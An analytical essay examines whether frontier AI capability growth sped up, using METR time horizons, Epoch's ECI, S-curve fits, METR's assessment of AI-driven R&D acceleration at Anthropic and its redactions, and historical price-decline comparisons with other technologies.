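On the new tasks, starting from the November version of GPT-4 instead of the March version removes almost all of the acceleration. The two versions have nearly the same horizon on these tasks, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, so the later start cuts out eight months without progress. On the old tasks, the November version was clearly better than the March one, and the acceleration remains even with the later start.

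The ECI has the same problem. Much of the acceleration it shows may come from the end of the long pause after GPT-4, not from a change in the underlying rate of progress.

Short windows also magnify the effect of errors in individual models' estimated time horizons. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is held at 60 minutes, the doubling time between the two models could be from 76 to 182 days. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower both models' horizons. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that METR's chart shows the trend over several years but not over shorter periods. It notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

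METR's correction in March 2026 slightly weakened the case for acceleration. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that the error had tended to make 50% time horizons too high for strong models and too low for weak ones, which exaggerated the gap between them. With METR's later estimate of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still at 60 minutes, the doubling time between the two models is 119 days instead of 113.

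Other reasonable choices could affect the estimates more. METR found that different curve shapes lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by that much would remove 0.6 doublings, more than a quarter of its gain over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lengthen the doubling time between the two models to about 164 days. It would remove less than a tenth of the gain since GPT-4, so estimates over longer periods would change less. Poleg, who charts METR's published results, lists METR's later doubling times as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, both close to the January figures.

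Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated from the data how much harder longer tasks are for AI, whereas METR assumes that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

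The best models passed through most of that easy range between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, so a small gain in ability could have looked like a burst of growth. But the easy range is unlikely to account for the whole change of pace, because METR's curve seems to follow ability well even where its minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's chart.

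### A lasting rate, a step or an S-curve

A faster average after 2024 could mean that progress settled at a higher rate, that one new training method temporarily sped it up, or that AI was on the steep part of an S-curve. Splitting Epoch's September 2026 scores into shorter periods helps compare these explanations.

| Period | Days | Rise in the best ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | 352 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
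| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 112 | 3.5 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 | 180 | 12.7 | 25.7 |
| o1 to GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 294 | 7.6 | 9.5 |

Capability grew exceptionally fast in the second half of 2024. Afterwards the frontier rose at 9.5 points a year, only a little faster than the 8 points a year that Epoch found before April 2024, so the late-2024 growth looks like a one-time jump. However, the 9.5-point rate is measured from o1, which scored above the trend, and a high starting point makes the later rise look smaller. From o1-mini, released three months earlier, to GPT-5 Pro, the rate was 12.8 points a year.

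A one-time jump alone still fits the data poorly. Growth should return to its old rate after such a jump, but METR's time horizon doubled about every four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, compared with every seven months before. Epoch's split between reasoning and non-reasoning models, which predicted best, includes both a jump and a steeper slope.

The steeper slope could still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on METR's January figures, says horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It predicts that they will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the computing budget. Suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year, and the share devoted to a new method starts at 1% and grows tenfold a year. Compute for the method then grows fortyfold a year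 until the share reaches 100% after two years. From then on it can grow only fourfold a year, so progress would slow even if the method worked as well as ever.

The main evidence for a lasting higher rate is how long the new trend has held. Epoch's line for reasoning models, which rises by 14 points a year, covers 21 months. But a temporary lift might also last about that long, so the length of the line is only weak evidence against one. Forecasts based on the older trend have also done badly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member says that forecasts made only a month earlier already felt "much too conservative". The growth rate from 2019 to 2025 would have put the best time horizon at slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

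Epoch's study can't rule out an S-curve, because none of its eight curves levels off and Epoch did not let the quadratic or exponential bend downwards. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had tried the same kind of curve and placed its inflection point, where gains start to shrink, far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

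A logistic S-curve approaches a ceiling *K*. When the horizon is *h*, its percentage growth rate is proportional to 1 − *h*/*K*, so the rate has halved by the inflection point, where *h* is half of *K*. On METR's old tasks, the horizon was about 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and about 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July. A curve with its inflection point between those two values would level off near 200 minutes.

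The fit has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero would be off by about 5, no worse than a 5-minute error for a model with a horizon of 162. The result therefore depends mostly on the most recent models, and the early exponential growth has little effect. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the curves minimize different kinds of error, and that they tested the curves only on data used for the fit.

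The curve also depended on where the data stopped. The horizon doubled about every 175 days over the 268 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the sample, which looks like a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its horizon on the same tasks was 289 minutes, well above the likely ceiling, and including it cuts the doubling time to about 115 days.

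The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the preprint appeared. Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.6, and the low end of METR's interval for its horizon is 5 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the episode to argue that every exponential eventually flattens, but not necessarily when someone analyses it. The conference version of the paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still places the inflection point in the past.

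Ge and colleagues' other model has fared better, partly because it is harder to test. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of base models and one for reasoning, so their growth rates add. If better base models alone would double the horizon once a year and better reasoning alone would double it twice, together they would double it three times a year. As each factor matures, it adds less growth, and growth continues only if something new replaces it. On this view, the long exponential in METR's chart is a series of S-curves, and growth sped up in 2024 because a new one started before the last had finished.

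The fitted model puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. When error is measured in minutes, it fits the time horizons better than METR's exponential does, but it has more parameters and assumes, without showing, that the two factors multiply. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flatten. By that time the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, so the ECI is a better place to look for the predicted slowdown.

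## Whether capability growth sped up again after October 2025

Ge and colleagues' model implied a slowdown in the second half of 2026, but none had appeared on the ECI by November. The best score rose from 162.5 in June to 174 on 9 November, set by Claude Fable 5.2. Growth may even have sped up again, as it did in 2024. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company has probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Public scores can be used to partly check this conclusion.

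### The public scores

The table divides the ECI records at October 2025, as METR does. The scores up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI's September data, and the last two come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

| Period | Days | Rise in the best ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 586 | 23.8 | 14.8 |
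| GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 245 | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 86 | 6.5 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 67 | 5 | 27 |

The best score rose by 21.8 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to Fable 5.2, about 1.5 times the earlier rate. Most of the speedup comes from the last two models. The same calculation in June would have given a ratio of 1.2.

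The dividing date matters just as much. GPT-5 came out two months before GPT-5 Pro and scored only 0.3 points less, so including those two months in either period lowers that period's growth rate. Splitting at GPT-5 instead gives growth of 16.3 points a year before and 19.1 after, again a ratio of about 1.2.

A change in the scale may also have raised the ratio a little. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch's switch to Bayesian statistics moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra's score moved more, from 167 on Epoch's page for the model in September to 169 in the November newsletter. If the newest models all gained two points between editions of the scale and the older ones none, Fable 5.2 would score 172 on the September scale, and the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.3.

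Fable 5.2 scored six points above Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, which reaches about 168 when extended to 9 November. That puts it about five months ahead of the line, whereas the record scores set in April and June were within two points of it. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point". But according to Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra has matched it, which makes a lucky result on one model look less likely.

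### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on a lot of information that outsiders cannot see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of their models), most of which METR used to analyse the data.

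METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's ECI. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Benjamin Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AECI contains more coding and multi-step computer work than the ECI, which relies more on mathematics at the top end.

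The interval accounts for errors in the scores but not for the choice of analysis method. When METR varied the method, its estimates ran from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. This judgement applies to well-specified tasks. METR is less sure about broader, vaguer work, and its staff still disagree about the evidence.

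When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. That is close to the ratio of about 1.5 from the public ECI records, though the two calculations use different data and methods. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9: Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

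The explanations have opposite implications for the 1.9 estimate. If, for example, Anthropic's early scores showed growth of 12 points a year when the true rate was 16, later growth of 22.8 would look like a speed-up of 1.9 times when the real one was only 1.4. If instead other companies had already inflated their scores by training for the tests, those scores would show less of any later improvement, and 1.9 might be the better estimate of how much faster the technology is improving.

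The ECI records give some support to the idea that Anthropic started from a low base. Anthropic lost the top position to OpenAI in September 2024 and did not regain it until Fable 5 in June 2026. A company that is catching up will improve faster than the field for a while, even if the frontier advances at its usual pace. This also fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that reasoning training reached Anthropic's models about a year late.

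METR accepts that its estimate could be wrong in either direction. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of part of the assessment, lists the reasons. The estimate may be too high because the AECI focuses on tasks with easily verified results, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects outside the tests.

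### A step at Claude Mythos or a new slope

A one-time jump can double a year's growth without a lasting change of pace. If an index normally rises 12 points a year and one exceptional model adds another 12 at once, the index gains 24 points that year and 12 the next.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had ready by April 2026, could have been such a step. In the system card (the report on tests and safety published with a model) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error.

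So the next model Anthropic released, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend, as one would expect after a one-time jump. But it scored lower than Mythos Preview and did not advance the frontier, so its score is weak evidence of how fast the frontier would rise next.

Todd, writing soon after Mythos Preview, considered four explanations for its score.

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.
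- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power to train it. Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large.
- The model had learned general skills of planning and correcting errors, which would help it with tasks of any length.
- AI had already made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

A fluke, a catch-up or a large training run would produce a one-time jump, while general skills or faster research could keep growth faster for longer. Todd found the first three explanations most plausible but could not rule out the other two.

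He also noticed that Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index but close to the trend on Epoch's. A reader of his essay pointed out that both claims came from the same data, because the Epoch figure was an estimate converted from Anthropic's AECI scores. Mythos was a leap beyond Anthropic's earlier models but an ordinary advance on OpenAI's and Google's, so a good explanation of the leap in April is that Anthropic was catching up with them. Todd expected an 80% time horizon of around six hours if the leap carried over to METR's tasks. Naam's figure of about four hours suggests a smaller leap.

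Evidence from unreleased models favours a faster rate of growth over a one-time jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which METR knows only by codenames. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* grants that the released models alone would support a jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate, but argues that this explanation doesn't fit once the internal models are included.

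The estimates moved in the direction he suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR arrived at 1.9 because it had data from newer, unreleased models. If there had been only a single step, data from newer models should lower the estimate. In the example above, the index gains 24 points in the year of the step and 12 in the next, so its average gain falls from twice the old rate to 1.5 times. For the estimate to rise as data arrive, either the slope must be higher or another step must have followed soon after Mythos.

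Including unreleased models can also make a trend look steeper if they are dated by the end of training while other models are dated by release. If a model scores 12 points higher than one released a year before it, progress by release date is 12 points a year. If the newer model is instead dated from the end of its training, two months before its release, the same gain appears to take ten months, a rate of 14.4 points a year. An error of this size would make progress look 1.2 times as fast, so it could explain part of METR's estimated speed-up but not most of it.

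Some internal models may also never become products. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2. A model too expensive or too risky to sell is still evidence of what the company can build. But a fair comparison would also need unreleased models from the earlier period, and The Indian Express mentions only one, from 2022.

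Fable 5.2 was released four days after METR's report, giving outsiders evidence they could check. Its ECI score is what we would expect if the speed-up were continuing. Together, its score and GPT-6 Astra's also mean that the rapid growth of late 2026 was not confined to one company.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute each year, but it had been doing so before October 2025 as well. Compute could explain the faster gains in capability only if its growth had also sped up. METR saw Anthropic's figures for the different stages of training and concluded that it had not.

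Worldwide figures are compatible with this. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. These figures cover all companies and all uses of AI, so they don't show how much computing any one company used for training. METR's conclusion doesn't exclude an especially large training run for Mythos, but it makes such a run a poor explanation for the whole year, since each later model would have needed another unusual increase.

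METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research usually yields less as the easier ideas run out. Without faster growth in compute, some other input must have increased a great deal. Anthropic's use of AI in its own research had, and staff told METR that it was speeding up their work. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

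The 80% applies to the extra speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the added 1. Without AI, on this simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2).

Staff polls suggest a far larger effect. In October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered informal questions on Slack with little thought, and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Todd mentions an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

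Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would raise the overall rate of progress only about 1.2 times, because their experiments also need computing power. If the same relationship holds for larger gains (a power law with an exponent of about 0.39), the pace doubles when researchers become six times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the real gain from Mythos Preview at 1.6 when staff were reporting 4. The same discount would reduce October's 12 to 4.8, a little short of six, which would speed up progress about 1.8 times. This calculation relies on many guesses, so it shows only that the effect could be large even if the polls overstate productivity gains.

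Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this increase, assuming that each line was as useful as before. In all of them, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. One common formula, for example, multiplies the square roots of two equally important kinds of work. If coding output rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

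Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. If useful output had risen only fourfold, the same formula would give 2. Kwa presents his conclusion as his own opinion and notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work AI does. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude had at least a collaborative role in more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of the areas measured.

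This is a striking change in six months, but a share of tasks does not directly measure how much faster research is going. If researchers are mainly waiting for experiments to finish, handing Claude a quarter of their other tasks may bring the next model little closer. The timing also counts against AI being the only cause of the speed-up, because Claude led almost none of the research in February, four months after METR's dividing date. Claude may have helped a great deal by then without leading the research, but METR is right to be cautious about what caused the early speed-up.

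### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

Anthropic's public estimates have been more modest than METR's. On 14 August it published a risk report covering the period to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's position was that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

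METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

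METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, went further after reading the November assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy. According to Zvi, she thought the company appeared to have passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

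METR (2026) had raised a related problem in the spring, when it objected that Anthropic's February risk report considered full automation of research but overlooked how much AI could speed research up before then. METR also found that the report relied on a small staff survey and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

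Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. According to Zvi, the Claude Opus 5.5 system card in September put it at 1.5 times or more, which left a doubling possible but not established. The Haiku 5.5 card gave a figure of 1.7. METR, the company's assessor, gave an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the two roughly agree.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different quantities. The August report was about how much AI speeds up research, while METR's 1.9 is how much faster scores have risen, whatever the cause. If AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7 and other changes supply the rest, then METR's claim that the pace has doubled and Anthropic's claim that AI has not doubled the company's speed can both be true.

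Outsiders can't settle such questions from the published assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been removed. Zvi notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was also redacted.

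METR says it found no sign that algorithms, data or compute would be a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more information came in, and it lacks confidence in its present view. This evidence is needed to judge whether the higher rate could last.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also promised an analysis by Anthropic "in the coming weeks".

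His reason is plausible, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR admits in its summary that this reliance is far greater than would be ideal, and that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to fit the evidence together. METR was not looking to confirm a belief, which counts in its favour. Zvi reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

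### Data that would separate a step from a new slope

Another year of ECI scores would help most in showing whether growth sped up. The table projects the best score, starting from Fable 5.2's 174, under three assumptions. The first is that Fable 5.2 arrived ahead of the trend, and the best score returns to Epoch's existing trend line for reasoning models. The second is that the recent gain was a lasting one-time jump, after which growth resumes at 14 points a year. The third is that growth continues at the 21.8 points a year seen since October 2025.

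| Assumption | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old line | 175 | 182 |
| Lasting step, then the old slope | 181 | 188 |
| New slope | 185 | 196 |

By May, a one-time jump and a lasting change in pace would differ by only four points, little more than the margin of error on a single recent score, which is about three points. By November 2027 the difference would be eight points, and scores from several record-setting models would make it clearer. A return to the old trend line would show up sooner, because the record score would hardly move for six months.

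Epoch would need to publish all the scores in one edition, since a two-point revision could hide half of the difference in May. Results from a fixed set of tests that the best models still partly fail would also help, as would results on work that a computer cannot grade. METR's estimate covers neither well.

However, a slower year would not prove that 2026 was a one-time step. OpenAI has said it slowed its frontier development, and Amodei wants speed limits for the industry. If companies hold back, scores could go back to rising at the old rate even though AI still makes research faster. Training dates and test results for unreleased models, published for both the earlier and later periods, would show whether the laboratories had slowed development or only releases.

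Evidence from other companies would test whether Anthropic was catching up. If AI is speeding up research everywhere, assessments like METR's should also find higher growth in internal scores at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, its growth should slow towards theirs now that it shares the lead.

Todd proposed watching revenue as well, because it is harder to manipulate than a benchmark. By his count, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total grows faster as the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. If one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue each year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold each year, their combined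 revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. Only faster growth within each company would count as evidence that capability growth had sped up, and even that could come from better marketing or a shortage of alternatives.

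## Rates of improvement and price falls compared with earlier technologies

ECI scores and time horizons don't apply to earlier technologies such as steam engines and solar panels, so price is the most useful basis for comparing AI with them. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of a fixed level of AI performance had been falling 13-fold a year, apparently faster than the price of any other transformative technology. This claim is easier to test than most because economists and engineers have collected prices for dozens of earlier technologies, some over centuries.

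### Moore's law and Wright's law

Historians of technology usually measure improvement by how much of something useful a product delivers for a given cost, size or time, such as watts per dollar for a solar panel or energy stored per kilogram for a battery. They plot the logarithm of this ratio and look for a straight line.

The best-known example is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Researchers now use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

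cost after *t* years = starting cost × e^(−*μt*)

Wright's law is older and ignores the calendar. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% every time the total number built doubled. The general form is

cost of unit number *x* = cost of the first unit × *x*^(−*w*)

and each doubling of total output cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*w*). Under Wright's law progress stops when production stops, while under Moore's law it continues with time.

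Wright's law and Moore's law often give the same forecast. Suppose solar panels get 20% cheaper with each doubling of total output, as Wright's law describes, and total output grows 30% a year. Output then doubles every 2.6 years, so the price falls by about 8% a year, a constant annual rate like the one Moore's law predicts.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies. It fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law was the most accurate. Moore's law was nearly as accurate because production of most of the technologies had grown exponentially.

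A 13-fold yearly price fall would also be unusual by the standard of Wright's law. If each doubling of total output cut the price by 20%, total output would have to grow almost 2,900-fold every year to produce such a fall. If total output grew tenfold a year, each doubling would have to cut the price by 54%. Practice at running AI models is therefore unlikely to explain much of the fall, most of which would have to come from research, better chips or competition.

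Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how far forecasts based on Moore's law tend to miss. They treated each year's change in the logarithm of cost as a steady fall plus a random shock that later years do not undo. In the simplest version of their model,

variance of the forecast error = *K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of years of past data. The first term covers future shocks, and the second covers the error in the estimated trend. With shocks of 15% and 20 years of data, a ten-year forecast will be right to within a factor of about 1.8 roughly two-thirds of the time. With three years of data, about what Epoch has for AI, the factor is 2.7. Past forecasts for 53 technologies had errors of about the size the model predicts.

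*Quantitative Empirical Trends in Technical Performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) fitted exponential trends to 28 technologies and found yearly improvement ranging from about 3%, for technologies such as electric motors, to about 65%, for optical communication. Even at the top rate, performance took about 17 months to double.

### Earlier technologies over the long run

The table gives yearly improvement factors for six technologies. A factor of 1.5 means that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much each year.

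| Technology | What the price buys | Period | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | One human-sized genome | 2001–2022 | 1.8 |
| Transistors | One transistor | 1968–2005 | 1.6 |
| Computing | A fixed amount of calculation | 1940–2001 | 1.5 |
| Lithium batteries | A fixed amount of storage | 1991–2024 | 1.15 |
| Solar panels | One watt of capacity | 1976–2019 | 1.14 |
| Lighting (UK) | A fixed amount of light | 1800–2000 | 1.04 |

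The sequencing figure is based on cost records from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, and the transistor figure on a price series Farmer and Lafond used. The price of solar modules fell from about $106 to $0.38 a watt, according to Our World in Data. For lighting, Fouquet and Pearson (2006) found in *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* that a given amount of light cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800. The factors for computing and batteries are based on comparisons Epoch AI published with its AI prices.

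William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) estimates that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, with a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. No other technology in the table has improved nearly as much in total, but computing took decades to get there, improving by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Light became thousands of times cheaper, but so slowly that few people would have noticed the change from one year to the next.

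### DNA sequencing after 2007

DNA sequencing improved about as quickly as AI during one period, which these averages don't show. Sequencing a human-sized genome cost the centres funded by the genome institute about $7.1 million in October 2007, about $343,000 a year later, and about $6,600 by October 2012. The cost fell because a new generation of machines read millions of short fragments of DNA at once.

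| Time since October 2007 | Fall in cost per genome | Factor a year | Fall in cost per million letters of DNA | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21-fold | 21 | 104-fold | 104 |
| 2 years | 102-fold | 10 | 509-fold | 23 |
| 3 years | 246-fold | 6.3 | 1,240-fold | 11 |
| 5 years | 1,080-fold | 4.0 | 5,700-fold | 5.6 |

In the first year, the cost per letter fell by five times as large a factor as the cost per genome. The institute assumed that the older machines, which read long stretches of DNA, had to read each letter of a genome about six times on average. It assumed about thirty times for the newer machines, because they read much shorter pieces, which are harder to fit together.

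Falling token prices can also overstate how much cheaper AI has become. AI companies charge by the token, and a reasoning model may need many more tokens than an older model to answer the same question. If the price per token falls tenfold but each answer takes five times as many tokens, the price of an answer falls only by half.

The drop in sequencing costs may also look more sudden than it was. The new machines had been on sale since 2005, but the institute recorded what its centres spent, and the centres all switched to the new machines within about a year. A record of the cheapest method available at each date would probably show an earlier and more gradual fall.

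After 2012 the cost kept falling, but only about 1.3-fold a year. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend by a decade would have been wrong by a factor of tens of thousands. (Nobody sequences a genome for a fraction of a cent.)

### Why a time-horizon doubling is not a transistor doubling

METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, while the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years under Moore's law. The two rates measure different things, so they don't show that AI is improving six times as fast as chips did.

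The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, so doubling it is different from doubling the number of transistors, which only adds more of the same part. A model that can do two one-hour tasks may fail at a two-hour task. The horizon can double because computing got cheaper, because model design improved or because developers spent more.

AI developers and users have been spending more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives one reason, drawing on an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord. Reinforcement learning makes harder tasks possible largely by letting a model produce longer outputs, which add to the cost every time the model does the task.

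Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the gains from better models from the gains from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, scores among the most cost-efficient models rose by 1.30 log-odds units a year. With the cost of running the test held fixed, they rose by 0.68, so about half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending. The result is less clear for the seven models that set records, where adjusting for cost made no difference.

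Tracking the price of a fixed level of performance avoids much of this trouble. Researchers choose a score, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond, and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Economists track the price of light or of sequencing a genome in the same way. This method also mostly avoids the problem that capability has no natural unit, because a model only has to reach the chosen score, and dollar prices can be compared across industries.

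However, changes in the price of a fixed level of performance show only how fast existing abilities get cheaper, which is just part of what people mean by progress. They don't measure the arrival of new abilities, because if nobody could buy an answer of a given quality last year, there is no earlier price to compare with this year's.

### Epoch AI's "price of thought"

*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, applies this method to five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the results in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Over about three years, the lowest price of reaching a given score fell 47% per quarter on average, or about 13-fold a year. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

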